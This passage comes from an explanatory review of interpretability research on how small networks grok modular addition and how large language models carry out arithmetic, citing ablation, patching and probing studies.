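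Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The ordinary sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. With k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities combine them into 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine for 1. The scores for all seven answers are as follows:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
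| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but with p = 7 the closest wrong answers score 0.62, compared with 1 for the right answer. The closest wrong answers differ for each frequency, so adding three frequencies gives every wrong answer −0.5 and the right answer 3. The extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113 and one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a tiny error could make one of them score highest. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

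### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

To check that the network uses this method, Nanda and colleagues looked inside it for each step. They started with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network stores for each symbol. When they broke these down into waves, only six frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. We would not expect this periodic structure if the network only stored unrelated answers.

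They then looked for the intermediate results, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), in the network's MLP layer. The weights that turn this layer's activity into scores respond almost entirely to ten patterns, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies. As a and b varied, the expected function of a + b accounted for 93–98% of the variation in each pattern's strength.

The causal evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring the effect. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten patterns from the MLP layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113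 answers equal probability.

These results rule out lookup for the finished network. If it had relied on stored answers, removing everything but five frequencies would have destroyed its performance. The description is still approximate, since the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores and 79 of the 512 MLP neurons did not closely follow a single frequency. But replacing the network's own scores with the formula's lowered the loss, so the unexplained part seems to be noise rather than a second mechanism.

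### Three phases behind one jump

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final mechanism to define two progress measures, which track its growth earlier in training, before it shows in the network's answers. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and should survive the removal, so excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memory.

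| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on held-out pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs therefore came at the end of a gradual change. The circuit for adding angles, meaning the set of parts that together carry out that task, had formed well before the jump. Accuracy rose when training removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

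The network answered the training pairs correctly throughout the second and third phases, from memory at first and by trigonometry later, so an observer could not have told the method from its accuracy on those pairs. The held-out pairs would also have misled an observer at pass 9,000, because poor accuracy on them suggested pure lookup when most of the algorithm was already in the weights.

Both measures depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues had found in the finished network, so they could not use the measures to predict when a jump would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that progress measures in general work backwards from a finished network, and that researchers have demonstrated them most completely in the controlled setting of grokking.

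### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can fill in the whole table correctly and still compute it differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. The other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines of a by those of b. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only add.

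The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name Pizza. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the two algorithms differ in what happens to the embeddings after attention, where the Clock adds angles and the Pizza adds the points themselves.

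The two methods give the following scores for one frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, several pairs have the answer 1, and the correct answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

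The Pizza is weakest on 2 + 6 because those numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint lies near the centre, where all the lines cross and a small error leads to the wrong slice.

Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network's score for the correct answer varied with the distance between a and b, while the other network's score mostly did not. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

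A single Pizza circle is thus a heuristic, reliable for some pairs and poor for others. Six circles compensate for each other's weak pairs and together form an algorithm for the 59 × 59 table, just as the two partial rules in the first section could together form one for two-digit sums.

Among networks between these two designs, those with stronger attention tended to use the Clock and those with weaker attention the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock. Some networks may have mixed the two methods, and many others used neither in a recognizable form. Among transformers with perfect held-out accuracy, only about 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that met the researchers' strict standard for a circle. A perfect score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network adds angles. Zhong and colleagues left most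 of the other solutions for later study.

The Clock and the Pizza differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. On this view, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the frequencies leaves only one. Both methods count as algorithms under either description, but only the more detailed description predicts trouble with 2 + 6.

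### Why training replaces memory with a rule

Training can go on changing a network that already answers every training pair correctly. One reason is weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. With weight decay, training tries to minimize

loss on the training pairs + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the pull. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use this to explain why the rule wins. Suppose a network contains one circuit that memorizes and another that follows the rule. Raising the scores of correct answers lowers the loss, but it takes larger weights, which the second term penalizes. The circuit that produces higher scores from the same total weight is more efficient, and training strengthens it at the other's expense. Grokking results if the rule is more efficient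 but slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation that adjusted the strengths of two fixed tables of answers, one of which was correct on new inputs. Generalization was delayed when the correct table was more efficient and slower to learn. There was no delay when both tables were learned at the same speed, and the simulation never generalized when the correct table was less efficient.

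A memorizing circuit has to store every extra training pair, while a rule already covers it. Memory should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets and the rule for large ones, with a critical size in between. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and they found both. In "ungrokking", a network that had reached perfect accuracy lost it after further training on a much smaller set. In "semi-grokking", a training set near the critical size produced a late jump to only partial accuracy, 83% in one example. Ungrokking means that a network can have an algorithm at one point in training and rely on memory later.

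Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, though. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular arithmetic unless they used weight decay or some other restraint on the network, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run with the million-step delay. The initial size of the weights also matters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks.

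Later work has tried to predict how long the delay lasts. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay to how much larger the weights are in the memorizing solution than in the generalizing one. For p = 97, memorizing a multiplication table required a weight norm (a measure of the weights' overall size) about 2.5 times that for addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long.

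Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race. For transformers of many sizes, they measured how long each took to generalize on modular division and how long it took to memorize an equally large table of random answers. Memorization time depended on the share of the network's storage capacity that the table would fill:

passes needed to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 × share)

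A network that needs half its capacity to memorize the training set takes about 3,100 passes to do so, while one that needs a tenth takes about 37. Large networks therefore tend to memorize first and generalize later. Smaller ones often generalized with no delay, even when they had room to store the training set. So the table-size argument from the first section doesn't work in reverse, because a network with room for the table may still learn the rule first.

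A network therefore doesn't need a long period of memorization before it learns a rule. The delay depends on particular training conditions, which researchers often choose to produce it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for p = 97 because larger training sets remove the delay.

### Rules and facts in the same network

Once a network has learned the rule for modular addition, it no longer needs any stored answers, so weight decay can remove them without reducing accuracy. A network that learns English past tenses needs the regular pattern but must also permanently store exceptions such as "went".

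Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce this situation to a problem that they can solve mathematically. Each training example is a random list of numbers x with the label +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a hidden rule:

label = sign of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )

where the hidden weights w are the same for every example. With probability ε the label is random, which makes it a "fact" that the learner can only memorize. Nothing in the data marks which labels are facts. The researchers measure two errors: the share of facts that the trained learner gets wrong when it meets them again, and the share of new inputs on which it departs from the rule.

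Farné and colleagues found that a single learner can both learn a rule and memorize facts if it has enough spare capacity. Regularization such as weight decay can improve its accuracy on new inputs but make it lose facts. With the right amount of regularization, many of the learners they analysed could reach the best accuracy on the rule, but far fewer could do so and keep every fact. In experiments with images, deeper networks that learned their own features reduced this trade-off. In the past-tense debate, the model supports Rumelhart and McClelland's claim that regular and exceptional cases don't need separate systems, though it can't show whether people have separate systems.

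A rule can also exist in a network whose answers are mostly wrong. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular addition after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. The networks memorized the wrong answers, which greatly reduced their accuracy on new pairs of numbers. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

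This filter turns every neuron's weights into regular waves, but it does not add the rule itself, because waves with unrelated starting points (phases) would not add numbers. In the trained networks, the phases of the waves for a and b added up to the phase of the wave for the answer, as the trigonometric method requires. The networks must have learned that relationship despite the wrong answers. Liu and Lu had less success separating whole neurons into rule and memory, because individual neurons took part in both.

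Memorization doesn't have to come first either. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained transformers to fill in a table that scores how well two strings of letters match, with four random bits attached to each answer. The bits follow no rule, so accuracy on them indicates how much the network has memorized. Early in learning, accuracy on training tables roughly equaled accuracy on new tables plus accuracy on the random bits, which suggests that rule learning and memorization both contributed from the start.

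In other cases a network learns the rule first, and memorization later displaces it. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on grids of black and white squares in which each small group of squares had to satisfy a parity rule. The generators learned the rule in about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They began to reproduce training images after a time that hardly depended on the rule but grew almost in proportion to the number of training images. More data therefore left more time to learn a hard rule before memorization began. However, the new images that obeyed the rule mostly recombined groups that had occurred in training. The generators may therefore have been doing something closer to looking up groups, even though their whole images looked as if they came from a learned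 rule.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) also found that generalization can be temporary. They trained transformers to predict sequences from a fixed number of random sources. With few sources, the networks memorized each one, and with many, they learned a general method that also worked for new sources. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorization. The two strategies used different circuits, so the researchers could follow the switch inside the network as well as in its predictions.

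### Held-out cells of a finite table

Held-out pairs in these experiments come from the same distribution as the training pairs. With a random split, every number normally appears in many training pairs, and some held-out pairs are mirror images of training pairs. Since a + b = b + a, a network that ignores the order of its inputs can answer 5 + 3 after memorizing 3 + 5. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), about a third of the 2,494 held-out pairs for p = 61 had their mirror image in the training set. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed mirror pairs from a table with p = 53, and accuracy after grokking reached only 85%. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller table, because the network generalized again when a larger share of the table was used for training.

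A stricter test than a random split withholds a whole region of the addition table. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on addition mod 113 and got perfect accuracy with a random split. They then withheld a square block of 441 cells, where both numbers were close to 56, and trained on the remaining 96% of the table. Accuracy inside the block fell sharply. They also removed some examples in the setting that Zhong and colleagues used. Accuracy on the missing examples rose after the network fitted the training data, but stayed well below training accuracy.

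Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers rely on similar training cases. This is plausible for GPT-2, since its earlier training on text may have given neighbouring numbers similar representations. The result doesn't overturn the ablation evidence that networks trained on random splits didn't need stored neighbours once they had the right frequencies. But it suggests that training may fail to find the rule when a region of the table is missing, even if plenty of data remains.

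Because the table is finite, Nanda and colleagues could test every pair that they had left out of training. No untested pairs remain on which the network could be computing some version of "quus" instead of modular addition. But the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number and cannot take in a third number, so nobody can test whether its algorithm extends to longer sums.

The networks are also tiny, and analysing even one took a lot of manual work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single moment in training, although findings can change with the random starting weights. Researchers have studied modular addition more thoroughly than most tasks. They have since found similar periodic features in large language models and have based proofs about small networks on the known circuit, but neither result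 means that a large model does ordinary addition the same way.

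## How language models add two numbers

The networks in the previous section performed only modular addition. A large language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, and it uses the same weights for many other tasks. To work out how it adds, researchers first have to find the small part of the model that does the adding.

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their running example is the prompt "226 − 68 =". These models process each number up to a certain limit as one token, so the prompt has four tokens and the answer, 158, has one. The models therefore have to choose 158 from about a thousand number tokens in one step, rather than write it digit by digit.

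### Finding the parts that compute 226 − 68

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model matters to the answer. The researchers first run the model on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the activity of every attention head and MLP layer. They then run "226 − 68 =" but replace the output of one part with its saved value. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that part affects the answer. Nikankin and colleagues measured the size of the effect as

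effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before patching and P\* is the same probability afterwards. If patching raised 38 from 1% to 10% and lowered 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect would be ½ × (9 + 0.5) = 4.75.

Few attention heads had much effect. In Llama3-8B, the same three heads mattered for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each copied a different token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the "=" position. MLP layers in the second half of the model then had strong effects at that position.

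Researchers can look for where a model holds the answer with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. In Llama3-8B, probes could read the answer accurately only at the "=" sign and only from about layer 16 of 32. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so this result needs causal evidence. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) provides some for three-digit sums. After layer 16, patching in the last token's activity from another sum was enough to make the model give that sum's answer. Removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of answers correct.

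Ablation tests whether the parts that patching identified are enough on their own. Nikankin and colleagues kept those parts, the circuit, and fixed all others at their average activity over many arithmetic prompts. This removes information about the particular sum. They then calculated circuit faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(full model) − N(nothing))

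N is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, so it equals 1 when the correct answer has the highest score. N(nothing) is the value of N when every part stays at its average.

The Llama3-8B circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. It reached 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division with six attention heads each, but only 0.90 for multiplication, even with 20 heads.

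A faithfulness of 0.96 does not mean the circuit gets 96% of answers right. Suppose N is 0.5 with nothing kept and 0.98 with the circuit kept. Faithfulness is then 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, even though some wrong number has a higher score than the right one. Counting correct answers is therefore a useful check.

### Partial rules in single neurons

An MLP neuron responds to a pattern in its input and, when active, raises the scores of certain tokens or passes information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama3-8B by the effect of patching each one. In the 16 layers that produce the answer, keeping about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) was enough for high faithfulness, for a total of about 3,200 neurons per operator.

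When the researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, many showed clear patterns. An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the top neurons into one or more types of heuristic:

| Type | Example of what the neuron responds to |
|---|---|
| Range | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | Subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
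| Equal numbers | Subtractions of a number from itself |
| Several results | Divisions whose answer is one of a few numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

The 91% figure depends on a fairly loose standard, because a neuron counted as a match if its strongest responses overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that the rule covers. The researchers also chose the types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model.

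Three partial rules are enough to determine the answer to 226 − 68. In this illustration, only the range rule comes from the paper's example:

| Rule | Numbers that fit this rule and those above it |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 | 158 |

The model's neurons add to the scores of many numbers, and the model outputs the number with the highest total rather than crossing out candidates one rule at a time. If each of the three rules adds one point, 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. Without the range rule, 158 would tie with 128, 188 and others. A model with many overlapping rules can lose one and still give the right answer.

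### What happens without a rule

To test whether the neurons matter in the way their labels suggest, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. For example, a rule for even first numbers covers 226 − 68. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less.

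A drop of 29 points leaves most answers correct. According to the researchers, this is because other heuristics still support the right answer and some neurons don't respond to every prompt that their rule should cover. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to a given prompt. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply.

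These results are strong evidence against lookup as the main mechanism. The important neurons respond to whole families of sums, and removing a family's neurons reduces accuracy on that family more than on others. Neither would happen if the model stored each answer separately. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". They also describe the heuristics as memorized rules, so the memorization they reject is the storage of individual answers.

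The heuristics developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. At each stage, the neurons in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero throughout, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. A lookup phase before step 23,000 remains possible.

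### Where the heuristics fail

The four models differ greatly in accuracy. The table gives the share of correct answers when both numbers are between 0 and 300 and the result is a single token:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

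Division means whole-number division here, and the answer to half of the problems is 0, which flatters the two weaker models.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more relevant heuristics on average, contrary to what the researchers first suspected, but those heuristics added slightly less to the correct answer's score. So the model seems to fail because its heuristics give the right answer too little support, not because it lacks relevant ones. The difference was small, though, and it doesn't explain why the support is weak.

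The circuit comes only from prompts the models answered correctly. This is a sensible way to find out how a model succeeds, but it means the faithfulness of 0.96 applies only to correct answers and doesn't measure the model's overall ability.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models as Nikankin and colleagues (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) and concluded that the models do use an algorithm. They used sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and added instructions to the prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, compared with 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test.

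Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. For a number a, the helix has nine coordinates: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each T gives a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position, so this circle records the last digit. The models could then add two numbers by adding their angles, much as small networks do for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

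| T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less any full turns | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

As in modular addition, the extra circles protect against small errors. The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on the circle for T = 100 but 36° apart on the circle for T = 10.

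The evidence includes a patching experiment on GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark took a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted the internal activity for the right one, which raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. A version rebuilt from only the nine helix coordinates raised it by up to 7.21, and a polynomial curve with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

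They also traced the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into one. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, but the Pizza method from the previous section shows that a network can combine points on circles in another way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the helices before and after the addition than for rotation. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, though Llama was the most accurate of the three.

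### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons in such models often take part in several unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers with 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. They then mapped which features influenced which.

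This let them trace the two heuristics described in the first section. In the rough-size path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the last-digit path, features for a 6 and a 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path can be slightly wrong without changing the answer, and the model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1.

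The last-digit path contains a lookup table of single-digit sums, which Claude has memorized. Claude also uses the table's entries outside arithmetic problems, which a stored answer to "36 + 59 =" could not explain. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 + 9 was active just before the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

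When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but has to develop its own way of doing it. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right and the method described would also produce it.

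Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does, so it could have missed a carrying step. Still, the citation experiment altered Claude itself, not the substitute model, and showed that the last-digit feature affects Claude's answers.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

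Of the three studies, one describes single neurons, one describes the arrangement of numbers across a whole layer, and one describes features in a substitute network. All three descriptions could be true of the same mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall in waves, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these inputs with waves fitted to them, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

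A neuron that responds only near the peaks of a wave behaves like a heuristic. If the wave has a period of 10 and peaks at 8, the neuron responds to 8, 18, 28 and so on, so it detects results ending in 8. If the wave has a period of 100 and peaks at 65, the neuron might respond from 50 to 80, from 150 to 180 and from 250 to 280. If it also uses the helix's straight coordinate, it could respond only from 150 to 180, like the neuron in the subtraction example. The two paths in Claude are also consistent with this account, because long periods indicate rough size and a period of 10 gives the last digit.

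In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that the model uses for addition. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than going around a circle of 12 months. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant activity from the month question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. This method recovered the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model got wrong, so many of the mistakes came from the conversion rather than the addition.

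The helix doesn't fully explain every operation or every model. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a larger set. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5 less well than a general statistical summary of the same activity. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B, a newer model that also reads images, and identified 22 directions, or patterns of activity across many neurons, that control its answers to addition and subtraction. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

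Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, so the difference may come from how it reads and writes numbers as well as how it calculates. The accounts seem compatible for addition in the Llama models, but the evidence that newer models work the same way is much weaker.

### The same sum as an equation, code or a story

If a model has rules for numbers rather than for particular strings of text, it should use them however someone words the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same problems written as equations, Python code and short stories. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiplication was 65% for stories, 75% for equations and 97% for code.

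The researchers searched separately for the most important neurons in each format and found a core group common to all three. Keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer preserved almost all performance on addition and subtraction. But the neurons did not always keep the same role across formats. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in every format, and the average over the four operators was 31%.

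Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model used the same circuit in both attempts, and that the circuit was in the wrong state when it failed.

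The experiment supports a shared circuit but can't fully explain the failures. The copied activity comes from late layers in a run that solved the same problem correctly, so it may already contain the answer. If so, copying it would correct the output no matter what had gone wrong earlier.

### Longer sums, one digit at a time

Many newer models read and write each digit as a separate token. These models usually write the leftmost digit first, so they have to account for carries from columns they haven't written yet. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to these models, because pen-and-paper addition depends on splitting numbers into digits.

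Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, one of these models, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They found that it seems to estimate each carry as a continuous quantity:

carry estimate = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The estimate for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, which makes the first digit of the answer 6.

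If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it should make mistakes mainly when the exact value is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, with off-by-one digit errors common near 1 and 2 and rare near 1.5. A simple noise model with a typical error of about 0.05 in the estimate explained 80% of the variation in error rates. With that much noise, the carry would be wrong about 2% of the time for an exact value of 1.9 and about 34% of the time for 1.98.

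They also pushed the model's activity directly towards the pattern for a higher carry, which raised the digit the model wrote. A smaller push was enough when the activity was already close to the boundary. The model thus seems to use the continuous quantity, at least at the final layer, where they ran this test.

When the model wrote a wrong digit, the correct one could often still be read from the model's activity. Wen and colleagues used probes for the column sum and the carry to find and correct such errors. The most aggressive version of their method fixed 44% of the wrong digits but made about 6% of the right ones wrong, so the share of correct digits rose only from 86.3% to 87.3%. A more cautious version reached 89.6%. When they supplied the true carry and used the probe only for the column sum, the share was 96.0%. This suggests that the model adds the digits in a column reliably but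 estimates the carry much less reliably.

Other studies find that models handle digits and carries somewhat separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. These stayed largely independent even when a change to the units digit should have caused a carry, so another mechanism probably handles carries. In Llama-3-8B, Yan could edit one digit of an answer, even though the whole answer is a single token. The digits are not fully independent in that model, though, since an edit that worked when the hundreds digit was 4 generally failed with a different hundreds digit until Yan rotated the directions involved.

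A model may also have the full answer before it writes the first digit. Juan and colleagues found 13 directions in Gemma4-12B that hold information about the result but barely affect the digit the model is about to write. They took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped the activity in these directions. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but 77.6% of the time its next digit came from the other answer. Ministral-3-14B showed the same pattern.

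The format of the training data can encourage a more exact method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer, which learned an explicit representation of the carry at each space. The paper suggests that large language models may lack such a representation because their training data never required systematic carrying.

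### When a set of heuristics is an algorithm

By the definition in the first section, Claude's two paths would be an algorithm for two-digit sums if the rough estimate were always less than five away from the true sum. They would not work for long numbers, because the estimate for two ten-digit numbers would need to be just as close, which requires an accuracy of about one part in a billion. A network whose estimates are off by a few per cent cannot do this in one step. Qwen's method is easier to extend because each digit requires only a column sum and a carry estimate, but it becomes unreliable when the columns to the right bring the carry estimate close to a whole number.

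Nikankin and colleagues have a good reason not to call the Llama3-8B heuristics an algorithm, since a model that gets 3% of additions wrong does not meet the definition. But people who know how to add also make mistakes. A correct procedure can fail because its steps are noisy, in which case the errors should occur mainly where a small disturbance changes the answer. An incomplete set of rules should fail on the inputs it doesn't cover, even without noise.

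The errors in Qwen look mostly like noise. The evidence from Llama3-8B is mixed. The problems it gets wrong have plenty of relevant heuristics, as we would expect if the errors were noise, but some neurons also fail to respond to inputs that their rules should cover. A model may also use both heuristics and exact calculation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about comparing measurements. Heuristics predicted the models' behaviour on that task better than the other explanations did, but the results could not rule out exact calculation alongside them.

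## Selective damage to patients, networks and model weights

The ablation experiments described so far removed parts of a network to find out how it performs one task. Researchers can also use damage to test whether two abilities, such as remembering exceptions and applying a rule, depend on the same mechanism. Neuropsychologists developed this approach by studying people with brain injuries, and the English past tense became one of their test cases.

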